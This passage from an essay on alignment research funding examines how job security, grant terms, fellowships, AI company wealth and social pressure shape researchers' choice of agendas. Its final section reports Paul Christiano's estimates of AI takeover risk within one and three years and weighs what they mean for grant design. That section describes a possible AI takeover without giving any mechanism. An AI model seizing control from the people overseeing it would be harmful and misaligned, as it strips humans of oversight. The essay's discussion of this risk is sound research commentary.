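The three grant-funded researchers in Arb's small agendas are weak evidence against the claim about job security, because most people with unusual agendas could lack secure jobs even if security makes a large difference. Suppose 100 researchers each have an unusual idea, and 10 of them have secure jobs. If all 10 pursue their ideas, and 18 of the other 90 do, an observer would meet 28 people with unusual agendas, 18 of them without secure jobs, and might wrongly conclude that security makes no difference.

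The same problem weakens the evidence for the claim. Russell and Bengio are easy to name because they are famous. Estimating the effect of tenure would require knowing how many tenured and untenured researchers had considered an unusual agenda, and nobody has counted them.

### Access to models and computing power

Researchers may choose agendas based on what they can afford to study. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry if they want to study the best models. Adam Gleave, the founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, said that academic computer science isn't set up to cover the cost of training those models.

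Someone without access to large models can still do mathematics. Two thirds of Arb's small agendas are theoretical or concern how several AI systems should behave together, and many of these need little computing. Most of the crowded agendas involve testing or modifying large models. If access explains the difference, an independent theorist and a company engineer may be equally conventional by temperament and each be using the equipment they have.

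Access to models probably explains part of the difference between companies and everyone else. It doesn't explain why so many of the independent researchers funded by the Long-Term Future Fund chose interpretability. They can study models that anyone can download, so a lack of access doesn't force them into theory. Transformer also reports that some company employees have little more access than academics do.

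Comparing tenured professors with independent researchers would partly separate the effect of job security from that of access to a company's models and computing power, since both groups usually lack that access. If the professors still chose more unusual agendas, access would be a less likely explanation. The few known cases give mixed evidence.

### Belonging to the field

Job security may do little to encourage unconventional work by researchers who are afraid of losing friends. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers were so afraid of publicly criticising powerful people that they let poor justifications for research go unchallenged. He thinks many people find it emotionally hard to consider alternatives because they want to stay in "networks of power, money, and ideological security".

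Ngo uses himself as an example. He recently reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared the community would alienate OpenAI, and he is horrified by how "sycophantic" he was.

Ngo also describes how this affected research. When OpenAI was developing WebGPT, a colleague argued that it was an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. That was enough to persuade several researchers who cared about alignment to work on it. He complains more broadly that people can justify almost any project by imagining a future in which it helps, so they choose the future that suits them.

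Several observations fit his account. Transformer found that the field's researchers in the San Francisco area often have friends, colleagues and partners in the same few offices. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* (2024) suggested that people imitate those who seem wealthy, confident and part of a growing group, and thought this described interpretability researchers much better than alignment researchers who expect to need years of philosophy and mathematics. *Expert Survey* likewise warns that newcomers may follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out more useful work.

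Friendship and training can also separate whole fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. That could reflect loyalty, but it could also reflect the two groups' different skills and interests.

Ngo's evidence is mostly about whether people criticised AI companies rather than whether they chose unusual research agendas. He relies partly on memory, and he acknowledges that employees don't normally criticise their employers in public. He published the essay after leaving OpenAI, when he no longer had a job there to lose and depended less on its staff for companionship and approval. We therefore can't tell from his own change of mind whether job insecurity or social dependence had held him back.

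If Ngo is right, a longer contract from the same small community would leave much of the pressure in place. An independent researcher's friends, funders and readers may all be the same people. Bergemann and Morris are much freer in this respect, because their reputations depend on other economists. Demski has felt drawn toward a shared outlook, with no sign that anyone coerced him. He and his collaborators gradually drifted apart over "matters of taste" for ten years, but in 2025 they seemed to find common ground.

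### How universities judge alignment research

An academic who works on alignment has to satisfy two audiences. Krueger says most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who was about to become a professor at Boston University, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students.

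A young academic therefore risks much less by choosing alignment than Russell's junior colleagues did in 2016, though mainly in its popular areas. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand from students and funders had pushed some language researchers towards mechanistic interpretability. Academics without secure jobs may have moved into this recently unusual subject because funding was available.

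The other audience is the alignment community outside universities, which has its own standards. A tenure committee may give little credit to work posted on that community's web forums. In 2023 Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Krueger has also warned that claims on these forums lead some established academics to think the participants are ignorant and overconfident. Academic language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering known methods.

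Students face a similar conflict. In one online discussion, a participant recommended doctorates as a way to explore, because a student with a relaxed supervisor gets three to five years of funding and can try at least two ambitious agendas. The supervisor also wants the student to publish well-recognised papers and get a good job, which this participant counted as an advantage but another saw as the main problem. The second participant knew roughly a dozen professors on a list of academics interested in AI risk, and guessed that only one or two would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work. A third participant thought a mathematics department might be better than a machine learning one.

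These are opinions about what supervisors and colleagues want. Krueger and Saphra don't describe a tenure committee rejecting someone for an unusual alignment agenda, so it's unclear how often that happens. Universities may also be most tolerant of the work they can most easily check. A mathematician can judge whether a theorem about intelligent agents is correct without agreeing that it matters for AI.

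### Whether the hardest problems are neglected or unproductive

tsvibt's complaint that "illegible" problems attract less money and fewer posts comes with some advice about honesty. Researchers should notice when they are secretly hoping that an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding. They can do some more legible work to support themselves, but they shouldn't take a loosely related job and then convince themselves that it addresses the hard part.

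A funder could reply that this work gets little money because it has produced little. The argument came up after Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett observed in *PSA* (2026) that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They took no position on whether this was a mistake and noted that neither of them works on alignment.

A commenter on *PSA* argued that theoretical research is in a slump because it's hard to see how it applies to language models. Five years earlier, the commenter said, people assumed that building a general intelligence would require deep insights into how intelligence works that would also help steer it. Companies then made rapid progress through trial and error, with more data and computing power. If alignment develops the same way, narrow questions about current models are the productive ones.

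Another commenter disputed this history, saying that many theorists had long thought large neural networks might be enough and that the Alignment Research Center designs its methods to work on them. This commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, and defended incremental research as useful for later systems, but also thought that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists all underrate foundational work. Someone sympathetic to mainstream research can therefore still believe that it makes up too large a share of the field.

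tsvibt's own assessment of the alternatives makes it harder to blame funders. Replying to a reader, tsvibt compared the task to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. Most current research is like drawing better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. The theory of agents is like mathematicians amusing themselves, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. The approach that would work fast enough is unknown to tsvibt and, as far as tsvibt knows, to everyone else. A funder who accepted all of this would still have no proposal to pay for, and could only support promising people and wait.

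Some unusual work does attract money. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has four funders and Bengio's Scientist AI has six, but both researchers already had reputations that could reassure funders. AE Studio avoids the need to reassure funders by paying for its own research, and has about 15 people working on approaches it considers neglected. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers doubt the field is on track to solve alignment. It presents this as a reason to pursue more neglected approaches, though it doesn't show that those approaches are any better.

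Both explanations predict that illegible work will have little money, so the shortage isn't evidence for one over the other. A better test would be whether funders are equally impatient with popular work that disappoints. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. Late that year, Arb estimated that 50 to 100 people were still working on sparse autoencoders and related methods, with money from "everyone, roughly". Some of those people had good reasons to continue, since the methods had already produced usable tools. But a theorist with one funder would probably have had less time after a similar disappointment to find out whether the idea could be saved.

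## Proposals to give alignment researchers more security

Researchers and donors have suggested several ways to give people more time for work that hasn't yet produced results. Nobody has tested these ideas by comparing alignment researchers who received extra security with similar ones who didn't, so the case for and against them rests on argument, personal experience and evidence from universities.

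### Awards or tenure instead of grants

In an online exchange from about 2018, one participant said that people who wanted to pay for alignment research should stop funding proposals and instead give the best researchers awards or tenure. In this plan, donors would judge technical work themselves or ask friends who could.

An award for existing work suits an agenda that is hard to explain, because nobody has to approve the idea in advance, but the researcher needs savings or another job until the award arrives. Tenure protects her later work but is expensive. A salary of $100,000 a year for 30 years would need about $1.7 million up front, if the money earned 4% a year above inflation. All the grants the Long-Term Future Fund has ever made would have paid for only about 20 such posts.

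Another participant, who was thinking of donating, feared feeling duped or embarrassed if they helped to pay for someone's tenure and that person then did poor work, or much less of it. They thought they ought to be neutral about this risk, but couldn't override "the social/face-saving part of my brain". Giving to an organisation would feel safer, but it would probably spend the money on growing.

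The donor was describing reputational herding from the funder's side. Someone who personally picks an unknown theorist takes all the blame if the choice is wrong, but can share that blame by giving to a respected fund instead. Tenure would free a researcher from this pressure, but a donor would first have to resist it to fund the position.

The first participant replied that people who take responsibility for a hard problem often feel they must use "defensible bureaucratic systems" instead of their own judgement. The donor thought this was reasonable in alignment, because people develop good intuitions when they quickly find out whether they were right, and alignment researchers rarely do.

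The two agreed that a charity could move some money from grants to awards or tenure and check whether the results improved. Using a charity would also avoid a tax problem. Donors can't deduct gifts to individuals, and the donor thought losing the deduction could cut funding by up to 40%. The donor proposed the idea to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks. There is no sign that BERI later offered anyone tenure.

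### Grants of two to five years

A 2023 proposal on another forum, much more modest than tenure, was for funders to give people with good records two to five years of money at a time. The proposer said that individuals usually got about 12 months of funding, however capable they were, and that even the largest organisations seemed to get money from their main funder only every two to four years.

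Longer grants would leave researchers more time for research and give funders fewer applications to read. The proposer thought career security was the bigger benefit, especially for older people and those raising children, and suspected that grantmakers overlook it because most of them have permanent jobs. Longer grants might also be cheap. Some researchers applied every year and had never been refused, so a longer grant would mostly commit money the funder was going to give them anyway.

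Some grantees supported this from their own experience. One had moved away from grant-funded work largely because of the insecurity. Another had misjudged the funding situation, applied late, was rejected and had to stop safety research for a while.

A participant who worked in grantmaking argued against giving researchers more security. A funder that promises $300,000 to one senior person for three years can't give the second and third years' money to a better newcomer. The participant also said that government offices, universities with tenured professors and large technology companies offer the most security and get the least from each worker.

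Others asked for evidence of that last claim and cited research linking job insecurity to lower productivity and worse health. Florida's experience doesn't support the claim either, since regular reviews of tenured professors did not make those who stayed publish more. Short grants also drive away good applicants who have mortgages or relatives to support.

The case for longer grants depends largely on whether the funder can recognise good work early. Suppose it supports 100 people, 70 of whom do good work. If it reviews them every year, identifies those not doing good work without error, and replaces them with newcomers of whom 70% do good work, it gets about 258 person-years of good work over three years. Three-year grants would produce 210. Security would have to make each person-year of good work 23% more valuable to make up the difference.

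Now suppose that each project has value only after three years of work, and that reviewers mistake 30% of the good researchers for bad ones at each annual review. Only about 34 of the 70 good projects would survive the two reviews. With three-year grants, all 70 would finish. Annual review therefore suits work that produces visible results each year and does the most damage to slow work that reviewers can't judge.

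Many funders also don't have several years of money in reserve. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund raised money to spend over the next year or so, and the participant from grantmaking said that donors criticised funders for holding on to money. A grant programme for community organisers briefly allowed two-year renewals, then dropped them because its own funding had become uncertain. A funder could promise a second year on condition that it still has the money, but that promise would fail during a general shortage, when a grantee would also find it hardest to get money elsewhere.

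A long grant can also keep people on the wrong project. Someone with two years left on a grant may carry on out of habit or duty, whereas someone who has to apply every year loses little by proposing something new. One participant noticed that having any grant made them less likely to change direction. A funder could avoid this by funding the person and letting them choose the project. If the aim is exploration, that freedom may matter as much as the length of the grant.

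By the end of the discussion, the proposer accepted single-year grants for people early in their careers, who need to switch projects more often. Longer grants would go to those with a track record. This would be easy to defend, but it would give security to people whose reputations already protect them. Newcomers would get no extra security, though the studies of analysts suggest they have the most to lose by departing from the consensus.

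### Rolling grants, notice periods and basic income

The critic of long grants suggested monthly grants that renew by default. The researcher and funder would roughly agree on what to expect, and the researcher would send regular updates instead of applying again.

Another participant compared an employee whom a company can dismiss at two weeks' notice with someone on a one-year contract. The contract gives about 50 more weeks of legal protection, yet many people would prefer the ordinary job because they expect it to continue. That preference can be reasonable. In the earlier example of an unusual three-year project, a researcher on one-year grants had a 36% chance of reaching the third year. With a rolling grant that has a 2% chance of ending each month, the researcher's chance would be 62%.

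However, frequent updates could make things worse for unusual work. In the earlier example, the conventional project has a 22% chance of producing its first visible result in any given month, and the unusual one has a 5% chance. A funder who looked for results in every update would usually see nothing from the unusual researcher for a long time. Similarly, in Manso's model, a series of short contracts rarely makes exploration worthwhile.

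A notice period would give researchers more security. Under a one-year grant, a researcher's guaranteed funding falls from 12 months to zero over the year, averaging six. Under a rolling grant with six months' notice, she always has six months guaranteed. The funder's outstanding commitment is the same on average, so the notice period need not tie up more money. It gives her time to find another funder or a job, but not to finish a three-year project that the funder no longer believes in.

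Tapering payments work in a similar way. In one participant's example, a grant of $1 million for next year would automatically come with $200,000 for the year after. At the same rate, someone living on a $100,000 grant would get about ten weeks' full pay if it weren't renewed.

Bridge loans are cheaper still. One applicant to a fast-grant scheme got a favourable answer within a week but still had no money two months later, and suggested that somebody could lend to people in this position. For a researcher on $80,000 a year, a loan covering three months' salary would be $20,000, which the lender would get back when the grant arrived. Loans would prevent many of the funding gaps that cause university laboratories to lose staff, but they wouldn't help researchers whom funders have turned down.

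The boldest suggestion was to give motivated people whose best work is hard to explain a basic income for several years. The participant who proposed it argued that funders lose a lot by insisting on explanations. If they want projects in the top 10% for both impact and ease of explanation, and the two are unrelated, only 1 project in 100 qualifies. The two might even be negatively correlated, since projects that are easy to explain are more likely to find money elsewhere.

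But a funder who ignores explanations still has to find the top 10%. Choosing applicants at random would find them only a tenth of the time, so in practice the funder would have to rely on past work or recommendations. The proposer also observed that people can't reliably rank experts far more competent than themselves. That is a reason to leave such experts alone, but it also makes it hard for the funder to tell them from confident people who are wrong.

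### Fellowships without conditions

*Alignment Fellowship*, a proposal from a prospective donor, resembles a small version of this basic income. The donor was considering paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they saw fit. The money was for those who wanted to work on existential risk but had to spend much of their time on something else for financial reasons. Members of an alignment forum would vote to choose the recipients.

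Readers liked the proposed funding more than the idea of awarding it by vote. If votes bring funding, researchers will campaign for votes, and the forum will attract people who mainly want to promote themselves. A vote is also poorly suited to finding someone whose agenda few colleagues share. One reader suggested a secret committee of about ten people with different views, each of whom would nominate candidates without needing the others' agreement. Another proposed a prediction market to forecast which projects a busy expert would like best, but a third replied that the market would repeat the expert's blind spots.

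The size of the stipend also affects how many people the scheme protects. The donor mentioned the Thiel Fellowship, which paid $200,000, as a possible model. Three fellowships of that size would cost $600,000. One reader with experience of making small grants thought about $75,000 a year would bring most of the benefit. At that rate, $600,000 would protect eight people for a year. The reader also favoured a minimal safety net of $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years. They had once paid about $12,000 for what they thought was a year of study by a mathematician, who went on to find "glitch tokens", strings of text that make language models behave strangely.

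That is one success, and the reader chose it as an example. A safety net this small would also exclude most people with children or high rent, whom the 2023 proposal was particularly meant to keep.

### What researchers can apply for now

Programmes that fund outside research mostly offer less security than these proposals would. The table draws on the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, and Manifund's and Anthropic's descriptions of their own schemes.

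| Programme | Who can get money | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies | £50,000 to £1 million per project | Length varies by project; pays monthly in arrears |
| Foresight Institute's AI grants | Individuals, teams and organisations | $4.5–5.5 million a year in total | Quarterly deadlines; aims to decide within eight weeks |
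| Manifund regrants | People and early projects that a "regrantor" chooses | Usually $5,000 to $50,000 | Fast decisions by one person |
| Anthropic Fellows | Individual engineers and researchers | Funding and a mentor | Work on the company's priority questions |

The Alignment Project is by far the largest. Its first projects received about £450,000 each on average. The programme's guidance on how it sets funding includes independent researchers, but its eligibility rules require every applicant to name an organisation, so someone without an employer would have to find a host or set up a company or charity.

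Because the programme pays in arrears, the organisation has to cover salaries until the money comes. Each payment depends on a report on progress towards agreed milestones, though the programme may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. The programme selects for ideas that go beyond incremental improvement, and also for tangible outputs and a team that seems likely to deliver them. These terms protect the funder against paying researchers who do little work. They suit a new method with a clear plan better than a project whose researcher expects to change the question halfway through.

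OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company said it gave the money because today's dominant methods may not work on more advanced systems, and the field would then need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from outside the companies. This is a rare case of a leading AI company paying for research because it might differ from the company's own.

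A company that funds research might favor work that suits it. OpenAI says its money only let the institute support more of the projects that had already passed review. The guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, but OpenAI joined after the first round had opened and says it did not influence the process.

Grantees can't count on a second award. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 projects, it said applications for another round would open in summer 2026. The institute now says on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

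Small grants can lead to secure jobs. In 2023, after Joseph Bloom had spent six months working independently, regrantors gave him $25,000 for another six months of research. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Manifund. Another $143,000 helped start the research group Timaeus, which later merged with a group called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund picked these cases to raise money, so they don't show how often small grants have results like these.

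Anthropic's fellowship offers a different way into alignment research. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. But the company sets the priorities, so a fellow who already has an unusual agenda would probably have to put it aside.

### Salaries at nonprofits and companies

A salaried post at a nonprofit protects a researcher from a single failed funding application, because the organisation can pay her from other money while it looks for more. Redwood Research, for example, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). A six-month stipend does not offer similar protection, even to someone certain of renewal.

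The organisation still depends on its donors, and losing one large grant can put everyone's job at risk at once. Employees also usually work on the research lead's agenda, so the lead may have a lot of freedom while everyone else has security without much freedom. Steven Byrnes's position at the Astera Institute shows that a nonprofit can pay a researcher to pursue his own agenda, but such positions seem to go to people already known for their agendas.

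AE Studio tried to fund neglected approaches to alignment with its own profits instead of donations. It was a software consultancy of about 150 people when it explained this plan. The company had previously put profits into devices that connect brains to computers, an idea that many people considered highly idiosyncratic when it began in 2016. Its first list of alignment ideas included copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy and training AI systems on signals from people's brains.

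The reasoning is that many long shots can add up to a good chance. If each of *n* approaches has a probability *p* of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If twenty independent approaches each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. That chance would be much lower if the approaches shared a mistake, for example if nothing learned from human brains carried over to AI. It would be only 18% if neglected ideas each had a 1% chance of working instead of 5%.

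Business income frees a researcher from grant panels but makes her depend on her employer's customers. It may also not have been enough for AE Studio, which now describes its alignment team as "Independent and grant-funded" and also offers its research to American defence and intelligence agencies. The company still looks for neglected ideas, and says it gives researchers engineers, managers and computing power to find out quickly which ones are real. Quick tests suit ideas that researchers can try on existing models, but are less helpful for a theory that needs five years before anyone can test it.

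### Whether the wealth of AI company staff is paying for independent work

Anthropic's employees could pay for far more security than any existing fund can. The company went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that, at that price, the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is worth about $112 billion. However, Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company describes the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

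Most of this money had not reached independent researchers by the end of 2026. Pollard notes that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some had money earlier because the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026 (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in the company's donation-matching programme, and that early employees could have their gifts matched three to one. None of these reports gives a figure for independent alignment research.

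The clearest link between AI company employees' money and research grants is still small. Manifund has asked employees who act as regrantors to pay for part of the budgets they hand out. It first tried this with Leo Gao's programme of very small grants. Its 13 regrantors together gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund hoped for $5 million in 2026.

Anthropic's planned charitable fund probably won't give alignment researchers more security. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing price. But the company says its safety and interpretability research belongs in-house, and its examples of uses for the fund are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers harmed by AI.

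Critics expect employees to favour research compatible with their employer's business. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that this could happen without anyone planning it, because many donors have similar preferences. Evaluations and alignment research that improves the company's products would get money, while groups that want the company to slow down or stop would get little. Transformer warns of groupthink because many potential recipients already share the donors' worldview.

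But Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and they needn't all agree. A researcher with an odd mathematical theory needs to convince only one of them, and some have worked on alignment for years. The criticism applies more strongly to research that could harm the company than to research its employees merely find puzzling.

If AI shares fell sharply, donors who hold them would give less, and AI companies might hire fewer safety researchers at the same time. A grantee could then lose both her income and her best alternative source of it. A donor could reduce this risk by selling shares early and setting aside several years of a researcher's salary in cash or bonds.

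Employees can also use the money themselves. Someone with $2 million after tax could live on $100,000 a year for 20 years without needing approval from an employer or funder. This may be the most complete form of security that alignment researchers are about to get, but it goes to people who have already spent years at a large company.

### If decisive events are only a few years away

All of these proposals assume that a researcher's next few years will resemble her last few. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, doubts this. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk at about 10% for the next year (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50%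 over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

On these numbers, a one-year project has a 90% chance of finishing before a takeover and a three-year project has a 50% chance, so the longer project would have to be worth 1.8 times as much to be an equally good bet. The real discount on longer projects could be larger, because research can also come too late without a takeover, for example if companies have already settled on a method for aligning the systems that matter most.

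Short timelines weaken the case for funding projects that take years and for saving money to pay for them. The $300,000 that would support one person for three years could instead support three people for one year now. Supporting three people is better only if the funder can find three good ones, and Manifund says AI safety lacks good opportunities for the expected funding.

A long funding commitment can be useful even when the project is short. A researcher who knows she will have an income next year can spend this year on something that will probably fail. The funder is paying for her willingness to take that risk now, so the commitment has some value even if the later years never come.

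Short timelines might also weaken career incentives. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky project, an insecure researcher chose the risky one only if her job was worth less to her than one ordinary result. Suppose the job is worth 1.5 such results, mostly because of the years ahead. If she comes to believe there is a 50% chance those years won't happen, the job's value falls to about 0.75 results, and she switches to the risky project even though her contract hasn't changed.

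Several things could prevent this. She still has to pay rent every month, whatever she believes about 2029. She may also doubt her own forecast and want a career in case it is wrong. If she thinks a few companies will soon make the decisions that matter, a job at one of them becomes more valuable in the short run, and getting one usually requires doing work they recognise. She would also care about her friends' opinions as much as before.

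People with short timelines may also spend the savings that make them independent. The small grantmaker who commented on *Alignment Fellowship* had spent most of their money over five years and could now afford only the smallest grants without fear of running out "before the world ends". Nobody has measured whether alignment researchers with short timelines choose bolder projects or have less saved.

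Christiano's expectations for alignment research support funding a variety of approaches more than offering long contracts. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they rapidly improve. If so, funders have reason to pay for many different approaches soon, including strange ones, and to find out quickly which deserve more work. Small, fast grants would do this better than a few lifetime posts.

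A 50% chance of takeover within three years still leaves a 50% chance of having longer. Someone who thinks, as tsvibt does, that nobody yet knows how to look for a solution will see little use in a year of quick tests and will put most of their hope in having more time. A rolling grant with six months' notice is a reasonable compromise for a funder who can't tell which view is right, because the funder doesn't have to guess how many years are left.
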